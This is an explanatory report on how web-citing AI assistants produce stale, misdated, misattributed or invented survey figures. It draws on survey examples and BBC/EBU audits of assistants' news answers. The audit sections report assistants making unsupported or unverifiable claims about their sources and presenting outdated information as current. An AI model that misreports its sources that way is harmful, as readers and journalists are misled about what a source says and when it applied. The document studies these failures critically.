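# Misdated and misattributed survey figures in AI answers that cite web sources

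## How an AI answer comes to cite a survey

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can search the web before they answer. When someone asks what share of a country's people believe in God or think divorce is wrong, the assistant often replies with a percentage and a link. The percentage usually comes from a survey in which a sample of the population answered a particular question on particular days, though sometimes there was no survey. Even when the assistant copies the number correctly, it misleads the reader if it presents an old figure as current, gives the wrong year or credits the wrong organisation.

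An AI answer that cites web sources is a retrieval-augmented answer, which a language model writes after a search has retrieved documents for it to use. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, having learned from a very large body of writing which piece is likely to come next. The survey figure has usually been repeated by several sources before the search retrieves it, so errors in its date or attribution can arise well before the assistant does anything.

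In a made-up example, a pollster called Strelsau Opinion interviewed adults in the country of Ruritania for the Hentzau Foundation in the spring of 2017, and 58% of them said that divorce is morally wrong.

### The survey record

The 58% means little without the facts that identify it. Together these facts make up the survey record.

| Part of the record | What it is | Ruritania (made up) |
|---|---|---|
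| Value | The number reported | 58% |
| Question wording | The words respondents heard or read, with the answers on offer | "Is divorce morally wrong, or not?" |
| Population | The group for which the sample stands | Residents aged 18 and over |
| Fieldwork dates | The days on which respondents gave their answers | 3 March to 9 April 2017 |
| Pollster | Who carried out the survey | Strelsau Opinion |
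| Sponsor | Who paid for it | Hentzau Foundation |
| Publication | Where and when the results first came out | The foundation's report, 12 September 2017 |

If any of the first four changes, the number measures something different. People who call divorce morally wrong do not necessarily want the law to forbid it, and the views of adults are not the same as those of voters. Dates are especially easy to confuse because one figure has several: the fieldwork dates, the release date on which the results first appeared, and the page date of every web page that repeats the number.

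*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, requires researchers to disclose who sponsored and conducted the work, the original source of funding if it was not the sponsor, the exact question wording, the population, the dates of data collection and the number of completed interviews. It also reserves the words "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from human beings, which rules out answers that a model generates in place of interviews (known as simulated respondents or silicon sampling).

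The European Survey Research Association's *Reporting on Opinion Polls in the Mass Media* (2026) advises journalists to publish a result only if the data collection period and the exact question wording are available. It also advises them not to publish anything from a study that names neither its commissioner nor the agency that did the interviewing.

### From the pollster to the web page

Much of a survey's record is lost before its figures reach the public. A figure usually passes from the pollster to the sponsor, then to a news report, and then to any number of later pages that repeat it.

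In the Ruritanian case, Strelsau Opinion delivers a technical report that contains every part of the record. The foundation's press release opens with the 58% and moves the fieldwork dates to a note at the end. A newspaper, the *Strelsau Herald*, then prints the percentage and the pollster's name but omits the dates and the question wording. Its headline is "Most Ruritanians think divorce is wrong".

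Real newspapers do much the same. Louwerse and van Dijk (2021), in *Reporting the polls*, averaged the results of thirteen earlier studies of poll coverage from ten countries. On average, 79% of news reports named the pollster, 67% named the sponsor, half gave the fieldwork dates and 32% gave the question wording. Not every study counted every item, and the rates varied widely between countries. In Flemish newspapers, only 16% of reports named the pollster.

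The results were worse in their own count of Dutch coverage before the elections of 2010, 2012 and 2017. Between 24% and 37% of the pollsters' own reports gave the fieldwork dates, so the dates were often already missing from the source. Between 0% and 5% of news reports gave them. The number of methodological details in a pollster's report had no significant association with the number that reached the news.

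These Dutch figures concern voting-intention polls in the last weeks of a campaign, and they may not carry over to surveys on religion or morals. Missing dates matter little to someone reading during the campaign, who can assume that a poll is recent, but they matter much more when the article is still online nine years later.

In *How survey results are reported in the media*, Bethäuser, Menold and Winker (2025) suggest several reasons why journalists leave so much out when they report surveys. These include limited statistical training, a shortage of time and space, a belief that method details confuse audiences, and the economics of the news business.

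The pollster has little control over any of this. The *Guideline on Opinion Polls and Published Surveys* (2014), from ESOMAR and WAPOR, two international associations of market and opinion researchers, says that a research organisation normally cannot be held responsible for how others later use its figures, but should be ready to correct misreporting that comes to its attention. The guideline also lets an article that summarises several surveys omit most of the detail, including question wording, but the article should still give the pollster, sponsor, timing and interview method.

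After the news report, the figure appears in encyclopedia entries, country rankings, campaign sites and blog posts. A page that takes the figure from the *Herald* can include only what the *Herald* printed, unless its writer goes back to the original report. The page also has its own date. Suppose a website publishes "Attitudes to divorce by country" in 2024, with Ruritania at 58% and a link to the newspaper. Most of the survey's record is missing from that page, and the date visitors see is seven years later than the interviews.

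### From the question to the cited answer

Suppose that in December 2026 someone asks an AI assistant how many Ruritanians think divorce is wrong. Companies and researchers have described in general terms how assistants produce their answers, but these descriptions don't cover surveys in particular. What follows about survey figures is therefore inferred from how the systems work.

The model first decides whether to search. According to *Web search tool*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, the model searches when a request depends on current or changing information, including statistics, and answers directly when it draws on established facts. A question about national beliefs could fit either category, because the answer is a statistic, but a country's moral outlook can also pass for established fact.

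If the model does search, it rarely sends the question as typed. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for "the latest" on a group of cancer drugs; ChatGPT might turn this into a search that ends in "2025", a year the researcher never mentioned. The model can also turn one question into several simultaneous searches, which Google's guide for website owners calls query fan-out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another technique, in which the model drafts a hypothetical answer and then looks for text that resembles it. The search for the Ruritanian question might read "Ruritania divorce morally wrong survey 2026". That wording favours pages that contain "2026", even if the interviews took place in another year.

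Next comes ranking. Google's AI features use the company's ordinary search ranking to find pages. Other systems search a collection of their own, and they match texts in two ways. Keyword methods look for the same terms. The alternative is to compare embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a separate model computes from a piece of text, and training has tuned that model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow. The pipeline in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) scores a text by the cosine of the angle between its arrow *d* and the question's arrow *q*:

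similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are largely unrelated. The system keeps the highest-scoring texts, and its designers choose how many.

Embedding similarity, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, is "a coarse proxy for relevance", according to *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025). For example, "In 2017, 58% of Ruritanians called divorce wrong" and "In 2025, 41% of Ruritanians called divorce wrong" have the same subject and nearly the same wording, so their scores may hardly differ. Many systems therefore add a re-ranker, a slower model that processes each candidate text together with the question and scores the pair again. Some also give more weight to recent sources when assembling the final set, which helps only if they use the date of the interviews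 rather than the date of the page.

The system often ranks passages rather than whole pages. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that named the technique. Later systems use other lengths, let passages overlap or split at sentence boundaries. Survey reports tend to put the percentage near the top and the fieldwork dates in a note at the end, so the model can receive the passage with the 58% but not the one with the dates.

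The model then writes its answer, which can draw on both what it retained from training and the text the search has just supplied. Lewis and colleagues call what it retained parametric memory because it is stored in the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Developers can update the searchable text by replacing documents, without retraining the model, but parametric memory stays as it was when training ended. A percentage stored there may have no date or source attached.

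Nothing in the design separates retrieved text from what the model learned in training. The system that Lewis and colleagues built could give correct answers that appeared in none of the documents it had retrieved, and it could complete a book title from memory after the first word or two. This is useful when the memory is right. But an answer about a survey may take the number from the page and the year or the pollster's name from training, or the other way round, and the finished sentence doesn't show which part came from where.

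Adding citations is the last step. According to Google's developer documentation, a Gemini citation links a passage of the answer, marked by its first and last characters, to a web address. A Claude citation consists of a web address, a page title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. An excerpt of that length is too short for a survey record. The model data box for newspapers in the ESOMAR and WAPOR guideline is about 275 characters long, without the percentage or the question, and the fieldwork dates start after the 150th character.

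The search results that Claude receives have the same gap. Anthropic lists their fields as the address, the title, the content, and a "page age" that records when the site was last updated. There is no field for fieldwork dates or the pollster, so the model gets those facts only if they are in the text of the page. Anthropic's own sample result shows that a page's date can be unrelated to the date of a fact on it. The sample is a Wikipedia article about the mathematician Claude Shannon, with a page age of 30 April 2025, which the model cites for Shannon's birth on 30 April 1916. Nobody would confuse those two years, but it is easy to misdate a 2017 survey that appears on a page from 2024.

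### Four errors

Four kinds of error can come out of this process. All the examples are made up and suppose an answer written in December 2026.

- A stale figure was right for its fieldwork dates, but the answer presents it as describing the present. Made-up example: "58% of Ruritanians think divorce is morally wrong", when a survey from 2025 has put the share at 41%.
- A misdated figure is a real figure with a wrong date or period. Made-up example: "In 2024, 58% of Ruritanians thought divorce was morally wrong." The year belongs to the country-comparison page; the interviews took place in 2017.
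- A misattributed figure goes to the credit of an organisation or page that did not produce it or does not contain it. Made-up example: "According to a *Strelsau Herald* poll, 58% think divorce is morally wrong." The *Herald* only printed the result.
- An invented source is a survey, report or link that has never existed. Made-up example: "The 2025 Ruritanian Family Values Survey found that 58% think divorce is morally wrong." Nobody ever ran a survey of that name.

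One sentence can contain more than one of these mistakes. For example, an answer that wrongly credits the *Herald* may also misdate the poll to 2024. Audits can measure how often assistants make such mistakes, though the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers answers about news in general, not only surveys.

The stale example shows the harm most clearly. Between 2017 and 2025, disapproval of divorce in Ruritania went from a majority view to a minority one, but the assistant tells its user that most people there still disapprove. If the user is a journalist or a legislator's aide, the error spreads further. ESRA lists surveys conducted too long ago among the common ways poll results mislead, and notes that such results influence both public opinion and political decision-makers. The citation offers little protection, because a reader who follows the link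 finds the 58% on the page, just as the assistant reported it, and has no obvious reason to look further.

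## Which date belongs to a survey figure, and when the figure is out of date

Besides its fieldwork, release and page dates, a survey figure often has a wave label and a year in its report's title. One figure with all five is in the *Tunisian Public Opinion Factsheet 2025* (2026) from Arab Barometer, a research network that surveys people across the Middle East and North Africa. The network interviewed 1,023 Tunisians in the autumn of 2025, and 31% of them rated the economy as good or very good.

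| Kind of date | What it records | Tunisian survey |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork dates | The days on which respondents answered | 30 October to 30 November 2025 |
| Release date | When the results first came out | February 2026, the date on the full report |
| Title year | The year in the name of a publication | 2025 |
| Wave label | The round of a repeated survey | Wave IX, August 2025 to May 2026 across nine countries |
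| Page date | The date shown by, or stored for, a web page | July 2026, for the factsheet |

Arab Barometer's full report, *Tunisia Report* (2026), covers the same interviews as the factsheet. The title year happens to match the fieldwork here, but a title can also name two years, or a year that covers only part of the fieldwork. For example, the Arab Center for Research and Policy Studies in Doha calls its latest regional poll both the "2025 Arab Opinion Index" and the *Arab Opinion Index 2024-25*. The interviews ran from November 2024 to August 2025, and the results came out in January 2026.

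Some sources misdate their own surveys, so an assistant could copy a page accurately and still get the date wrong. The press release for that poll, the Arab Center's *Findings of the Arab Opinion Index 2024–2025* (2026), is dated 6 January 2025, seven months before the last interviews, and gives October rather than November as the start of fieldwork. Arab Barometer's page about wave VIII gives September 2021 as the start of the round, but the first interviews listed in its *Wave VIII Technical Report* (2024) took place in September 2023. That report's running title is "Wave VII".

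### The interviews date the opinion

Readers need a survey's fieldwork dates, when the interviews took place, to know which events could have influenced the answers. The release date depends on how long the organisation took to write up its results, and the date on a web page may change because somebody repaired a link.

Arab Barometer's previous survey in Tunisia ran from 13 September to 4 November 2023, and Hamas attacked Israel during the fieldwork, on 7 October. According to Arab Barometer's *Tunisia Report* (2024), 40% of Tunisians had a favourable view of the United States before the attack, and 10% did three weeks later. Anyone who dated these figures by the year on the report's cover would place both after the attack. Even the fieldwork dates are too coarse here, because an average over the whole period combines opinion from before and after the attack.

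An answer can give both the publication year, which identifies the document, and the fieldwork dates, which show when people held the opinion. The publication year is useful because libraries, footnotes and search engines all use it, and a reader who wants to check a figure has to find the publication first. If the fieldwork dates are missing, the release date still shows that the interviews took place earlier, but not how much earlier.

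### A 2013 report with interviews from 2008 to 2012

The gap between fieldwork and publication is unusually wide for *The World's Muslims*, which the US-based Pew Research Center published on 30 April 2013. The report draws on more than 38,000 face-to-face interviews about the religious, social and political views of Muslims in 39 countries and territories. Interviewers worked in 15 sub-Saharan African countries in 2008 and 2009, and in the other 24 in 2011 and 2012. Pew had already used some of the African interviews in a 2010 report and data from all 39 countries and territories in an August 2012 report, so the same African interview can appear under three publication years.

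Pew Research Center's *Appendix C* (2013), on methods, lists the fieldwork dates for each of the 24 later countries. Fieldwork began in Albania on 24 October 2011 and ended in Kyrgyzstan on 25 February 2012. The metadata for a copy of the appendix give 17 July 2024 as the date it was last modified. Software that relied on this date would place the interviews more than twelve years too late.

People still quote the report in the present tense. In June 2016 Donald Trump said that, according to Pew, 99% of people in Afghanistan "support oppressive Sharia law". A fact-check by Moorthy (2016), *Trump mostly correct about Sharia law support in Afghanistan*, rated the statement mostly true. Pew had interviewed Afghans in November and December 2011, more than four years earlier.

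In a more recent case, The Washington Times (2026) used AI to help produce a March 2026 article that credits "Pew Research Center's 2013 survey" with the finding that 86% of Muslims in Malaysia, 84% in Pakistan and 74% in Egypt "favor" making sharia the official law. Pew is the correct source, but the year is wrong because the interviews in those three countries took place between November 2011 and January 2012. The present tense is also a problem because it presents fourteen-year-old answers as opinion in 2026. It is unclear from the newspaper's notice about AI whether software or a staff member supplied the year and the tense.

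Egypt is the riskiest of the three to quote this way. *Morsi's Election Highlights Egyptian Views of Islam's Role in New Democracy* (Bell, 2012) describes other Pew surveys there, which show that opinion was changing quickly around the time of the interviews. Between 2010 and the spring of 2012, the share of Egyptians who saw Islam playing a large role in politics rose from 47% to 66%, while the share who viewed Islam's political role positively fell from 82% to 64%. The 74% comes from the middle of this period of change, before the country's first free presidential election, and there is little reason to think that it stayed the same afterwards.

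### Figures that rest on more than one survey

Fieldwork dates are harder to apply when a figure comes from several rounds of interviews. The World Values Survey, an academic project that asks people in many countries the same questions, ran its seventh wave from 2017 to 2022. Because "wave 7" identifies a questionnaire rather than a date, someone who quotes a national figure from it should give the fieldwork dates for that country. A ranking of countries needs the full range of dates and a warning that some people answered before the Covid-19 pandemic and others during it.

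The problem also affects shorter waves. Arab Barometer dates its wave VIII interviews with Palestinians to between 28 September and 8 October 2023, and those with Iraqis to between 13 May and 19 July 2024. Roughly the first seven months of the war in Gaza fell between the two sets of interviews.

A rolling poll average combines the polls from a recent period and drops older ones as new ones arrive. Suppose a website puts support for the Ruritanian government at 44% on 5 December 2026, based on the mean of five evenly spaced polls with interviews between 1 October and 28 November. The date on the chart is the day the site last calculated the average. If support was falling steadily, 44% describes its level around the end of October, the middle of the polling period, and support was already lower by the time the chart appeared.

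Researchers also pool the years of a repeated survey to get a larger sample. *Religion and Economic Attitudes in Arab Countries* (2026) combines three waves of the World Values Survey, with interviews from 2005 to 2022, for ten Arab countries. A pooled percentage is an average weighted by sample size. For example, 1,000 interviews in one year at 60% and 3,000 in a later year at 40% give 45%, which is not the share in either year. A pooled figure should therefore be dated to the full span of the interviews. The paper is mainly about how religiosity relates to economic attitudes, and it compares people within the same country and wave, so a change in the overall level of religiosity affects its results less. An assistant would be misusing the paper if it cited it for how religious Arabs are in 2026.

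New studies of old interviews need the same care. In *The effect of religiosity and cultural conservatism on digital privacy concerns*, Haider, Martin and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 18,160 adults in five Arab countries. The article came out online in 2025 and in print in 2026, but the interviews took place between 2017 and 2022, so the opinions date from those years.

One report can contain several fieldwork periods for the same country. For the American figures in a September 2025 report, Pew Research Center (2025) used three surveys. One lasted a week in the summer of 2023, another took place in February 2024, and the third ran from July 2023 to March 2024. Each figure therefore needs the date of its own survey rather than a single date for the whole report.

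### When a newer survey replaces an older one

An old figure isn't necessarily out of date. The Jakarta Post (2013) reported that 72% of the Indonesian Muslims Pew surveyed in the autumn of 2011 favoured making Islamic law the country's official legal code. That result remains true of 2011, but the claim that 72% favour it now can go out of date, and the best way to check is to repeat the survey.

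A newer survey can show whether an older figure is out of date only if its question, population and method are comparable to those of the older survey. Pew Research Center surveyed the subject again between June and September 2022, in six countries in South and Southeast Asia, three of which had also been in the earlier study.

| Muslims who favour sharia as official law | 2011–12 | 2022 | Change that affects the comparison |
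|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 86% | 86% | Interviews moved from people's homes to mobile phones |
| Indonesia | 72% | 64% | None in the way of interviewing |
| Thailand | 77% | 67% | The earlier sample covered five southern provinces only |

The 2022 figures for Malaysia and Thailand are from Pew Research Center, and the one for Indonesia is from The Diplomat (2025). Religion Unplugged's *Religion And National Identity Linked In Southeast Asian Countries* gives the interview methods.

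The Indonesian surveys are the easiest to compare because interviewers met people face to face both times and asked similar questions. The earlier question explained sharia as "Islamic law", according to the wording in Newswav's *Nearly nine in 10 Muslims back making Shariah code Malaysia's 'official law'*, but the later one, which Voxdash reproduces, did not. The eight-point fall is probably real, so the 2022 figure should replace the one from 2011. In Malaysia the percentage stayed at 86%, so quoting the old figure as current in 2022 would have been careless but accurate, unless the switch to telephone interviews hid a real change.

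The Thai figures are a poor basis for any claim about change, because the ten-point drop may reflect the difference between five southern provinces and the rest of the country more than a change in opinion. Thailand's 67% and Indonesia's 64% in the 2022 survey are not directly comparable either, because the survey asked Thai respondents about Muslim-majority areas and Indonesian respondents about the whole country.

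A later figure is also available from a Pew Research Center study of religion in public life, which surveyed 36 countries, with fieldwork outside the United States from January to May 2024. The Diplomat compared that study's 93% for Malaysia with the 86% from 2022 and took the increase as a possible sign that secularism is waning. The figures show an increase only if both surveys measured the same thing, so writers and AI assistants should compare the two questionnaires before repeating the claim.

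### A rule of thumb for age

Often there is no newer survey, and someone has to judge whether an old figure is still close enough to use as a current one. A rough way to judge is to compare how fast opinion changes with how much two surveys can differ by chance alone.

Any sample differs a little from the population. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error is

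margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 1,000 respondents and a share near 50%, this comes to 3.1 percentage points. If a second survey of the same size follows, both results contain chance error. The two errors are independent, so they partly cancel out, and the margin for the difference is √2 times larger rather than twice as large:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.044, or 4.4 points

Two such surveys can therefore differ by up to about 4.4 points by chance, even if nobody has changed their mind. Dividing this by the yearly change in opinion gives an age limit for a survey figure. If opinion moves 1.5 points a year, the real change exceeds the chance difference after about three years (4.4 / 1.5 = 2.9).

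This limit is approximate. If opinion has moved by exactly 4.4 points, a repeat survey has only about an even chance of showing a difference larger than random variation would explain. For an 80% chance, opinion must move about 6.3 points, which takes a little over four years at the same rate. A simpler test is whether the old survey's margin of error still covers today's opinion. That limit is 3.1 points, which opinion reaches in two years.

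The calculation also assumes that both surveys drew simple random samples of 1,000, that the share is near 50%, that opinion drifts steadily in one direction, and that chance is the only source of error. At a share of 10%, the chance difference shrinks to 2.6 points, so the limit is shorter.

Surveys rarely use simple random samples. Interviewers usually visit clusters of households, because travelling to 1,000 scattered addresses costs too much. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so a clustered sample is less precise. Statisticians express this loss of precision as a design effect, the factor by which the variance grows compared with a simple random sample. The margin of error grows by the square root of that factor. For Pew's 2011 survey in Indonesia, which had 1,880 Muslim respondents and a design effect of 2.3, the formula gives a margin of 3.4 points, the same figure The Jakarta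 Post reported.

The table applies three of the design effects that Pew Research Center published for 2011 to samples of 1,000.

| Design | Design effect | Chance difference | Years at 1.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 1.0 | 4.4 points | 2.9 |
| As in Tunisia | 1.6 | 5.5 points | 3.7 |
| As in Indonesia | 2.3 | 6.6 points | 4.4 |
| As in Turkey | 5.2 | 10.0 points | 6.7 |

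Tunisia and Indonesia are more typical than Turkey. In Pew Research Center's *Methods in Detail* (2014), national samples of about 1,000 have margins of error between 3.8 and 4.5 points. Chance alone can make two such surveys differ by 5.4 to 6.4 points.

In the table, the Turkish figure takes longer to appear out of date only because it was less precise from the start, which hides real change for longer. The simple random sample is the better guide to when to look for a newer survey, whatever the design of the old one.

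How soon a figure goes out of date depends far more on how fast the answers change than on the survey's design, and that speed has to be estimated from earlier surveys that asked the same question. The measured change was zero over a decade in Malaysia and about three quarters of a percentage point a year in Indonesia. The share of Tunisians who rated the economy as good rose from 11% to 31% in the two years to late 2025. At that rate of ten points a year, the figure is out of date in about five months. A single expiry date for all surveys would therefore make little sense, and even figures from the same report can go out of date at different speeds.

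### The rule on a fast-moving question

The American polling company Gallup has asked about same-sex marriage since 1996, when 27% of US adults thought it should be legal. Support was 42% in 2004, 61% in 2016 and 71% in 2022. It rose by an average of 1.9, 1.6 and 1.7 points a year over the three intervals, which is unusually steady for public opinion. At 1.7 points a year, the rule gives a limit of 2.6 years.

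The readings since the peak are a small test of the rule. Gallup found 71% again in 2023 and 69% in 2024, which it called statistically similar to the record. In May 2026 it interviewed 1,001 adults and found 65%, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows*. A writer could therefore still quote the 2023 figure as current in 2024, but not in 2026. That roughly fits the rule's timing, although opinion was now falling rather than rising. Measuring from a record high tends to exaggerate a decline, because chance usually contributes to a record. Chance is a weaker explanation here, though, because Gallup found 71% two years in a row. The share who consider same-sex relations moral followed a similar path. It rose by nearly 30 points in the two decades after 2001 and was 62% in the new poll, Fortune (2026) reports.

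Opinion within a group can also change much faster than the national figure. Among Republicans, support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2022 to 41% in 2025, nearly five points a year. If about 300 of the 1,000 respondents are Republicans, the chance difference for that group is around eight points, and support fell by more than that in less than two years.

### Why a trend line cannot stand in for a survey

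Extending a trend to update an old figure can make it less accurate, even in a series as steady as Gallup's, because earlier readings don't show when a rise will stop. The method would have worked for a long time. Someone who extended the line from 1996 and 2004 would have predicted 64% or 65% for 2016, when Gallup found 61%, which is much closer than the old figure of 42%. But the same method applied in 2016 would have predicted 78% for 2026. The actual figure was 65%, so the prediction would have been off by 13 points, while the unadjusted 2016 figure was off by only four.

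Arab Barometer's figures on religion turned even more sharply. BBC News' *The Arab world in seven charts* reported that the share of people across the region who described themselves as not religious rose from 8% in 2013 to 13% in a survey of more than 25,000 people in late 2018 and early 2019. Its headline asked whether Arabs were turning their backs on religion. Tunisia had the largest share, at 31%, up from 16% in 2013 according to Middle East Eye's *New survey reveals drop-off in religiosity across Arab world, especially North Africa*. A comment on Arab Barometer's website at the time cautiously suggested that the region could be far less religious within decades if the trend continued.

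The share fell in the next wave of face-to-face surveys, in 2021 and 2022. Arab Barometer's *MENA Youth Lead Return To Religion* (2023) gives 27% for Tunisia and shows a fall in most of the other countries too. If the Tunisian share had kept rising by three points a year, as it did from 2013 to 2018, it would have reached 40% in 2021, which is 13 points too high. The error is larger for Tunisians under 30. Their share had risen by 24 points to 46% in 2018, so the same calculation gives about 60% for 2021, while the survey found roughly 31%.

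The rule of thumb works better than the trend line here, but imperfectly. At three points a year, it would have classed the Tunisian 31% as out of date after about 18 months. That was reasonable for young people, whose figure fell by 15 points, but may have been unnecessary for all adults, whose figure changed by four points, a difference that two samples of 1,000 could show by chance.

The return to religion that Arab Barometer reported in March 2023 may already have been over by then. In a study summarised in Religion Watch's *Trends among Arab Muslims point beyond revival versus secularization* (2025), Arman Azedi of American University divided Arab Barometer's data into three periods. Religiosity fell until 2019, rose sharply during the pandemic, and began to fall again from late 2021. From 2010 to 2022, the religious and non-religious shares both grew, while the share of people who called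 themselves "somewhat religious" shrank from 56.7% to 47.5%.

An outdated figure can also look accurate if a trend reverses. In 2016, 58% of Tunisians said that a man should have the final say in all family matters. The share was 43% in 2021 and 57% in late 2025. An assistant that quoted the 2016 figure as current would have been wrong by 15 points in 2021 but, by coincidence, by only one point in late 2025. Someone who compared only the 2016 and 2025 surveys would conclude that opinion had hardly changed. The speed of change has to be calculated between successive surveys, and even then it may miss a reversal if the surveys are far apart.

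Arab Barometer has surveyed Tunisia twice more since its 2021 survey. Its *Wave VIII Questionnaire* (2024) shows that the 2023 round included a section on identity and religious practice. Arab Barometer finished the interviews for wave IX in May 2026 and scheduled the data release for the autumn. Figures for how religious Tunisians are now would come from these two rounds. A writer can still quote the 27%, but only for 2021–22.

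## What audits of AI assistants' news answers have found

Several organisations have put fixed sets of questions about news and public affairs to AI assistants and graded the answers. None of these audits set out to measure how often an assistant gives a survey the wrong date, so their error rates apply to survey figures only by inference. They are still relevant because an assistant finds news articles and survey reports through the same kind of search. The graders also recorded two failures that matter for surveys: old information presented as current, and claims that the cited page doesn't support.

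### From one broadcaster to 22

In December 2024 the BBC asked OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news. It told them to use BBC News sources where possible, and during the test it lifted the block that normally keeps AI companies off its websites. According to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*, 45 BBC journalists graded the answers on seven criteria.

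*Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that BBC journalists found at least some issues in nine out of ten answers and significant issues in 51%. The rate of significant issues ranged from just above 40% for Perplexity to more than 60% for Gemini. Several errors involved time. When asked for the latest on the Scottish independence debate, Copilot relied on a single BBC live page from 2022. It also gave the wrong year for the death of the singer Liam Payne.

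The BBC's test covered one publisher in one language, so the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised a larger one. Twenty-two public service media organisations took part, from 18 countries and in 14 languages. They shared 30 core questions, which the organisers took from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each organisation put the questions to the free versions of the same four assistants, starting a new chat for every question. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, used both Finnish and Swedish. Journalists graded 2,709 of the 2,760 possible answers. The rest were mostly refusals, failed attempts and answers that nobody was available to grade.

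The EBU reports a significant issue in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. The table breaks down the significant issues. Its last column is based on the counts in the appendix and excludes errors in direct quotations. With those errors included, 20% of the answers have a significant accuracy issue.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, without quotations |
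|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% |

Gemini had by far the most sourcing problems and the fewest factual errors. An assistant can evidently get its facts right without showing where they came from, so it might give a correct survey percentage that the reader can't trace to a pollster or a date.

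Gemini also raises the average share of answers with a significant sourcing issue, which drops from 31% to 18% without it. In 42% of its answers Gemini gave no link to a specific page, and in 54% it made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to verify, often by crediting a broadcaster without linking to anything it had published. The wording of the test may partly explain this. Every question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU suspects that Gemini responded merely by mentioning the outlet's name. Someone asking about attitudes to divorce would rarely add such a request.

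Only the BBC took part in both rounds, so its answers are the only evidence in the two studies of whether the assistants improved. The share with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. If both sets were simple random samples, chance could explain a difference of about eight points, so the 14-point fall is probably not due to chance alone. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, a drop that chance could explain.

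The two rounds differed, though. The BBC used the Enterprise version of ChatGPT and the Pro versions of Copilot and Perplexity in the first round, and free versions in the second. Questions for the larger study also had to be chosen further in advance, so the stories were less likely to be still developing on the day of the test. Assistants are known to struggle with developing stories, so the second set of questions may have been easier.

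### How the journalists graded

The journalists in the larger study rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and editorialisation (adding a point of view that the cited source didn't express). For each criterion, they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An accuracy error was significant, rather than "some issues", if it could materially mislead the reader. The 45% includes every answer rated as having significant issues on at least one criterion.

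That group could therefore include both an answer that names the wrong pope and one that is entirely correct but lacks a link. Readers can easily mistake the 45% for the share of false answers. The 20% figure for accuracy problems is closer to that share, although it also includes altered quotations.

The context criterion covers a kind of error familiar from survey reporting. ChatGPT told VRT, the Flemish broadcaster, that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Both numbers were in the source, but the researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the events, and they found that climate change had intensified 25 of those. The correct share is therefore 86%, not 11%. A survey percentage can mislead in the same way if, for example, the answer omits that the pollster asked only married respondents.

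To make the ratings fair, the organisers hid the assistants' names from the 271 journalists, gave them written and video briefings, and told them to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant produced it. Project teams then checked every significant issue for evidence.

The share of answers with a significant issue still varied widely between organisations, from 26% to 67%. With about 120 answers in each set, chance would usually move a result no more than about nine points from the average, so it can't explain the whole range. The EBU says that assistants may be worse in some languages and that some newsrooms may have been stricter than others, among other possible reasons. It also says that it did not design the study to compare countries.

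Answers that cite survey figures would be harder to grade than most of these. A journalist has to know that a newer survey exists to notice that a percentage is stale, and has to find the fieldwork dates, which the cited article may not give, to notice that the year is wrong. Participants in the study said that checking a single answer could take several hours even without these complications. A grader in a hurry could pass a misdated figure because the percentage matches the linked page.

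### Three categories for errors of time

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), by Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, accompanies the larger study and sorts its examples into types of failure, three of which concern time.

| Category | Definition in brief | Example from the study | Nearest survey error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date information or statement | Something that may once have been true no longer is, which makes the answer inaccurate | Copilot named Francis as the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death | A stale figure |
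| Inaccurate representation of chronology | The answer puts events in the wrong order, misplaces them relative to the present, or mixes up editions of the same event | In June 2025 Copilot wrote that two astronauts were expected back on Earth in February | A misdated figure, or one wave mistaken for another |
| Out-of-date sources | The cited source is too old to answer the question | Copilot cited a BBC article from 2006 for a current bird flu vaccine trial | An old survey report cited for present opinion |

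The chronology category is the broadest. The toolkit illustrates mixing up editions with the British general elections of 2017 and 2019. In a similar case, the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked who had won the legislative elections, and Copilot gave the 2024 results, although Portugal had voted again in May 2025, about a month before the question. An assistant that reports wave VII of a repeated survey as though it were wave VIII makes the same mistake, but surveys attract far less coverage than elections, so fewer readers would notice.

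Out-of-date statements and out-of-date sources often occur together, because an assistant that copies an old page will usually repeat what was true at the time. But either can occur without the other. Some assistants misreported information that was correct and current on the cited page, and an old source is suitable for a question about the past.

These definitions fit news articles better than surveys. A news article's date is usually a fair guide to the age of its contents, but a page from 2024 can contain a survey from 2017. A grader who judges sources by the date on the page would not flag the older survey. None of the three definitions includes fieldwork dates or a rule for classifying a 2017 survey that an assistant has misdated to 2024. If the cited page gives the correct year, the error would also fit the toolkit's category for lack of fidelity to sources.

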